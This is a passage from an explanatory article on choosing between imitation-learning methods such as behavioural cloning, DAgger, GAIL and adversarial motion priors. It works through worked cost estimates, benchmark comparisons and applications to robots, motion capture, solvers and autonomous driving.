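Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, gave cloning and GAIL the same number of tuning trials on four simulated robots, and cloning scored higher on three. But the comparison favoured cloning, because the recordings came from datasets of a million steps and GAIL's reinforcement learning algorithm was weak. On Walker, that algorithm reached only half the return of the recordings even when it trained on the true reward.

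Newer forms of cloning, such as *diffusion policies*, which turn random noise into a short sequence of actions, may also remove the need to switch to another method. *GrOMP* (2025), a paper on robotic assembly, states that they need more than 100 demonstrations for tasks of medium precision. In a simulated insertion task described below, 50 were enough, but the policy received 36 exact measurements instead of camera images.

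### Five questions in order

If cloning fails the test, five questions narrow the choice.

1. Can the expert answer queries during training? If not, DAgger and its variants are impossible.
2. Can the learner practise safely and cheaply? GAIL depends on this, and so does plain DAgger, though for far fewer steps.
3. Can the expert recover from the learner's mistakes? If recovery is cheap, Li and Zhang's rule favours queries as long as one costs less than R/μ recorded pairs. If one mistake ruins the run, labels for the states after it are worth little. More demonstrations of the dangerous moment, or practice at it in a simulator, are then a better purchase.
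4. Can the learner represent the expert's policy? If so, Spencer and colleagues recommend collecting as much data as possible and cloning it. If not, recordings and a simulator can still be enough, provided that the expert sometimes visits every state the learner reaches. Where the recordings lack some of those states, they see no substitute for repeated queries.
5. How many demonstrations exist? A handful of recordings and a good simulator make the strongest case for GAIL. With plenty of recordings, cloning often catches up.

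Spencer and colleagues conjecture that many real tasks need only recordings and a simulator. As the table shows, the first two questions mostly determine which method to choose.

| | Practice is safe and cheap | Practice is unsafe or expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Expert can answer queries | DAgger or GAIL, depending on the bill | Takeovers by a human supervisor |
| Expert can't answer queries | GAIL or one of its successors | Cloning, with more varied recordings |

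For the bottom right cell, *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) mentions the common technique of adding random noise to the expert's actions. If the noise pushes the machine off course during recording, the data will include the expert's corrections.

A project that can query an expert also has to decide how many demonstrations to record before the first query. A larger starting set does not always reduce the number of labels needed later. On the double pendulum, Firouzkouhi and colleagues started their selective method, CRSAIL, with between 1,000 and 10,000 labelled states. It needed 164 further labels when it started with the smallest set and 466 when it started with the largest. Starting with the smallest set therefore required by far the fewest labels overall, although a harder task might need a larger one.

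### Working out the bill

The cost of a method is the sum of three products:

cost = (price per demonstration × demonstrations) + (price per label × labels) + (price per step × environment steps).

The example below uses assumed prices. An expert costs $60 an hour and takes 5 seconds per label. A simulator runs 5,000 steps a second on a computer that costs $2 an hour. A robot takes 20 steps a second and costs $30 an hour in wear and upkeep. The example applies these figures to the kart's 15,000 labels and the 25 million steps GAIL used on Hopper.

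| Item | Quantity | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of 1,000 steps, at 20 steps a second | 4 | 3 minutes | $3 |
| Labels | 15,000 | 21 hours | $1,250 |
| Practice in a simulator | 25 million steps | 1.4 hours | $3 |
| Practice on a robot | 25 million steps | 14 days | $10,400 |

With a simulator, GAIL costs about $6 and DAgger about $1,250. On the robot, GAIL costs more than eight times as much as DAgger. A million robot steps cost about $417 at these prices, so GAIL would cost the same as DAgger if it needed 3 million steps. Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which cut GAIL's steps by an average factor of ten, would need 2.5 million steps and cost $1,040, slightly less than DAgger.

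The price of a label matters just as much. At the kart's real-time rate of five labels a second, the same 15,000 labels cost $50. At that price, practice on the robot is cheaper only if it takes fewer than 120,000 steps.

These figures illustrate the calculation and are not a measured exchange rate, because the label and step counts come from different tasks. Nobody has shown that the kart would need 25 million steps of practice, or that Hopper would need 15,000 labels. A closer comparison is possible for hopping robots. Firouzkouhi and colleagues found that DAgger needed about 3,900 labels after starting with 1,000 recorded states. That would cost about $330, which moves the break-even point to about 800,000 robot steps. Even here, the two experiments used different experts and different standards of success.

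The simple cost estimate also leaves out several expenses, including resets. At 1,000 steps per run, 25 million steps take 25,000 runs. If one run in ten needs a person to spend a minute resetting the scene, the resets take 42 hours and cost $2,500, twice the price of the labels.

To tune a DAgger policy, an engineer can retrain it on stored labels as often as necessary, but standard GAIL needs new trial runs for every setting. Trying twenty settings with GAIL would take 28 hours in the simulator or 289 days on the robot.

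The cost of labels also depends on when the expert stops labeling. On the double pendulum, stopping DAgger once its performance came close to the expert's would have cut the cost from $1,295 to $159 at the assumed rate.

### Experiments that ran both methods

Only a few studies have tested DAgger and GAIL on the same tasks. The most widely used benchmark is in *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque et al., 2022), which presents a free software library of the same name. The table shows the benchmark's average returns for each method over five training runs.

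| Task | Random | Expert | Cloning | DAgger | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −356 | 2,408 | 1,953 | 2,321 | 2,126 |
| HalfCheetah | −272 | 3,465 | 3,446 | 4,172 | 3,010 |
| Hopper | −60 | 2,631 | 2,243 | 442 | 2,671 |
| Swimmer | 1 | 298 | 283 | 289 | 294 |
| Walker | −22 | 2,673 | 2,512 | 2,669 | 2,643 |

Cloning closed between 84% and 99% of the gap between random and expert behaviour, so the other methods had little left to gain. DAgger did better than GAIL on Ant and HalfCheetah, GAIL did far better on Hopper, and the two performed about equally on Swimmer and Walker.

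Two of DAgger's scores look odd. Its return on HalfCheetah is 20% above the expert's, which is hard to explain if it was copying that expert. On Hopper, it did much worse than cloning, although Firouzkouhi and colleagues got DAgger close to expert level on a hopping task. The Hopper score may be low because the library keeps a run going after the robot falls. The dataset could then fill up with states where the robot is lying on the ground, much as the Mario dataset filled up with scenes of Mario stuck against an obstacle.

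The benchmark can't show which method needs fewer resources. Gleave and colleagues report returns but not the number of labels or environment steps used to achieve them, and they give the training settings only in the library's code.

Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues (2024) used a harder task in *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation*. A simulated two-armed robot had to pick up a part with four holes and fit it over four pegs, with about a millimetre to spare. In one version, the experts' actions and the robot's observations were exact, and in another, both contained random errors. The table shows normalised rewards averaged over ten policies. Every method except DAgger used 50 demonstrations.

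| Method | No noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, simple network | 0.36 | −2.43 |
| Cloning, diffusion policy | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| DAgger | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| GAIL | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Expert | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Simple cloning failed under noise, while DAgger and GAIL both solved the problem. The diffusion policy also solved it, without expert queries or practice runs. A project in this position would do better to upgrade its cloned policy than to switch to DAgger or GAIL.

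Each GAIL policy also took 128,000 rollouts and about two days to train, while the other methods needed hours or less. When Drolet and colleagues shifted each method's settings by 15% around their best values, GAIL's average reward fell to −1.35, while every other method stayed between 0.25 and 0.35. They suggest that more training time would have helped GAIL here.

One comparison measured GAIL's expert data in demonstrations but does not report how many labels DAgger received from its expert, a scripted controller that could answer any number of queries. Gavenski and Rodrigues also do not say how many labels DAgger used in the maze experiments. They classify GAIL as a method that doesn't interact with the environment during training, but Ho and Ermon's algorithm does.

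Direct evidence is therefore thin. None of these three comparisons reports expert labels and environment steps side by side, and all used programs as experts. Theory doesn't establish how many environment steps are equivalent to one expert label either. Li and Zhang's analysis doesn't count environment steps or include a comparison with GAIL.

### Motion capture, where nobody can answer

Motion capture records how a person's joints move, but not the motor commands that would make a robot move the same way. The person can't supply those commands either, because the robot has motors instead of muscles, and different weights and proportions. Cloning and DAgger both need the expert's actions, so cloning can't be the first method to try here. A GAIL-style discriminator can work without actions if its input is only the movement.

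Xue Bin Peng and colleagues developed this idea for simulated characters in 2021 as *adversarial motion priors* (AMP). Engineers first adapt the recorded poses to the robot's body. The discriminator then receives two successive poses and learns to give a score D near 1 to recorded motion and near −1 to the robot's own. In a common version, which *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) uses, the reward for style is

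r = max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²).

A score of 1 earns a reward of 1, a score of 0 earns 0.75, and a score of −1 earns nothing.

AMP differs from plain GAIL in one important way: the engineer also writes a reward for the task, such as walking at a requested speed. The recordings only have to show what natural movement looks like. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses 127 walking clips and combines the two rewards as

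total = 0.9 × task + 0.1 × style.

If both rewards range from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.9 for the task and 0.1 for style, a robot that walks clumsily at exactly the right speed earns at least 0.9, while one that stands still in a perfectly human pose earns at most 0.1 from style. The weights determine which goal takes priority when the two conflict. The task reward can also cover goals that human recordings don't contain. For instance, the robot in *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) wears decorative shells, and some of its reward terms protect them from hard impacts.

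*DAMP* (2026) contrasts AMP with methods that make a robot follow one recorded motion moment by moment. AMP lets the robot choose its own timing, but this freedom causes a problem when the recordings contain several styles. According to *T-GMP* (2026), standard AMP can blend them into one indistinct way of moving.

Recent systems deal with this by giving the discriminator information about which recordings apply. *T-GMP* gives it a map of the ground ahead. *Humanoid Dodgeball* sorts 90 clips of people dodging into four groups by direction and trains a discriminator for each. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) uses one discriminator for walking and running, which also receives the requested speed, and another for getting up after a fall. Without recordings of people getting up, GAIL's learner would have to discover how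 to recover by chance.

Demonstrations can come from an optimiser instead of people. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, computed reference motions this way and used the discriminator to assess forces, momentum and contact with the ground. Their simulated humanoid withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than one trained with AMP did at the same 80% success rate, and it recovered in 47.9% less time. This suggests that a natural-looking pose is a poor guide to balance after a push.

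### A planner or solver as the expert

Companies often train a policy to imitate a solver because the solver is too slow for daily use. A trained policy can assign a patient to a doctor in milliseconds, while the solver may take seconds or minutes. Speed matters less during training, when the solver can run overnight on many machines. At 10 seconds per label and $2 per machine-hour, 15,000 labels cost $83, and forty machines would produce them in about an hour.

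DAgger is the natural choice on cost when labels are cheap and a simulator is available, but it doesn't always improve the policy. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* tested several solvers as experts on a scheduling problem in which patients arrive at random. DAgger helped mainly when the expert knew in advance which patients would arrive. Such an expert can prepare for arrivals that the learner can't foresee, so the learner is likely to end up in situations the expert would have avoided. For experts without this knowledge, a single batch of recordings already worked well.

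The choice of solver mattered more consistently. The best policies came from an expert that planned for several possible futures at once. Letting the solver stop once its answer was provably within 2% of optimal roughly halved the computation and reduced quality little. An engineer with an algorithmic expert should therefore first check that the expert doesn't use information the learner lacks, then loosen the solver's precision, and only then try repeated queries. This advice is based on a single scheduling problem, but each step takes little effort to test.

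### A real vehicle

On public roads, neither millions of steps of free practice nor plain DAgger is an option. Zhu and Zhao say imitation suits driving because practice on real roads can be dangerous and human driving data is easy to collect.

It therefore makes sense to start with behavioral cloning on a large set of recordings. The policy can then train further in a simulator, but good results in one place may not carry over to another. In *Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Mid-level Input Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2023), GAIL drivers scored 67 out of 100 in one simulated town and 22 in another. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other violations. Real streets differ from a simulator at least as much as two simulated towns differ from each other.

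For the last stage, a safety driver can sit in the car and take over when necessary, as in HG-DAgger. The cost then depends on the hours of supervision, not the number of labels. A hundred hours cost $6,000 at the assumed rate, however often the driver intervenes. Much of the early testing of this approach was on driving. *GrOMP* lists HG-DAgger and MEGA-DAgger, which learns from several imperfect experts, as methods tested on vehicles rather than robot arms.

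### Combining recordings, practice and queries

Combining sources makes sense if one leaves gaps that another can fill using less of the budget. For example, queries are most useful where the recordings have no example and the learner can't find the answer through practice, or where the simulator is wrong. The simplest combination is Li and Zhang's Warm-Stagger, which uses recordings first and queries afterwards.

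With a working simulator, the engineer can train the policy in simulation before asking the expert for labels. Training starts from the recordings and continues until the results level off. The engineer then runs the policy under supervision to find the states where it still fails, and the expert labels only those. For the simulation stage, the earlier results favour pretraining the reward along with the policy, as in the CoPT-AIL method of Xu and colleagues.

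The cost of labels also depends on how the expert provides them. Li and Zhang note that a short burst of corrective driving may be cheaper than labelling each state in it separately. At 20 steps a second, a five-second takeover gives 100 labels for 8 cents, while labelling the same 100 states one at a time takes over eight minutes and costs $8.33. Neighbouring states are nearly alike, so the 100 labels are less informative than 100 from different runs would be, but probably not a hundred times less.

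Adding more sources does not guarantee a better policy. *Human-Like Autonomous Driving on Dense Traffic* (2023) combined GAIL with a dataset that grows during training, as DAgger's does. The resulting drivers had overall acceleration figures close to people's, but their acceleration rose and fell with their speed, unlike human drivers'. The paper still described a form of cloning as promising.

Each round of queries should therefore produce enough improvement to be worth its cost. If a person had provided the labels in the object-fetching experiment at 5 seconds each, the second and third rounds of DAgger would have cost about $2,250 each, and their gains were small enough that they could have been due to chance.
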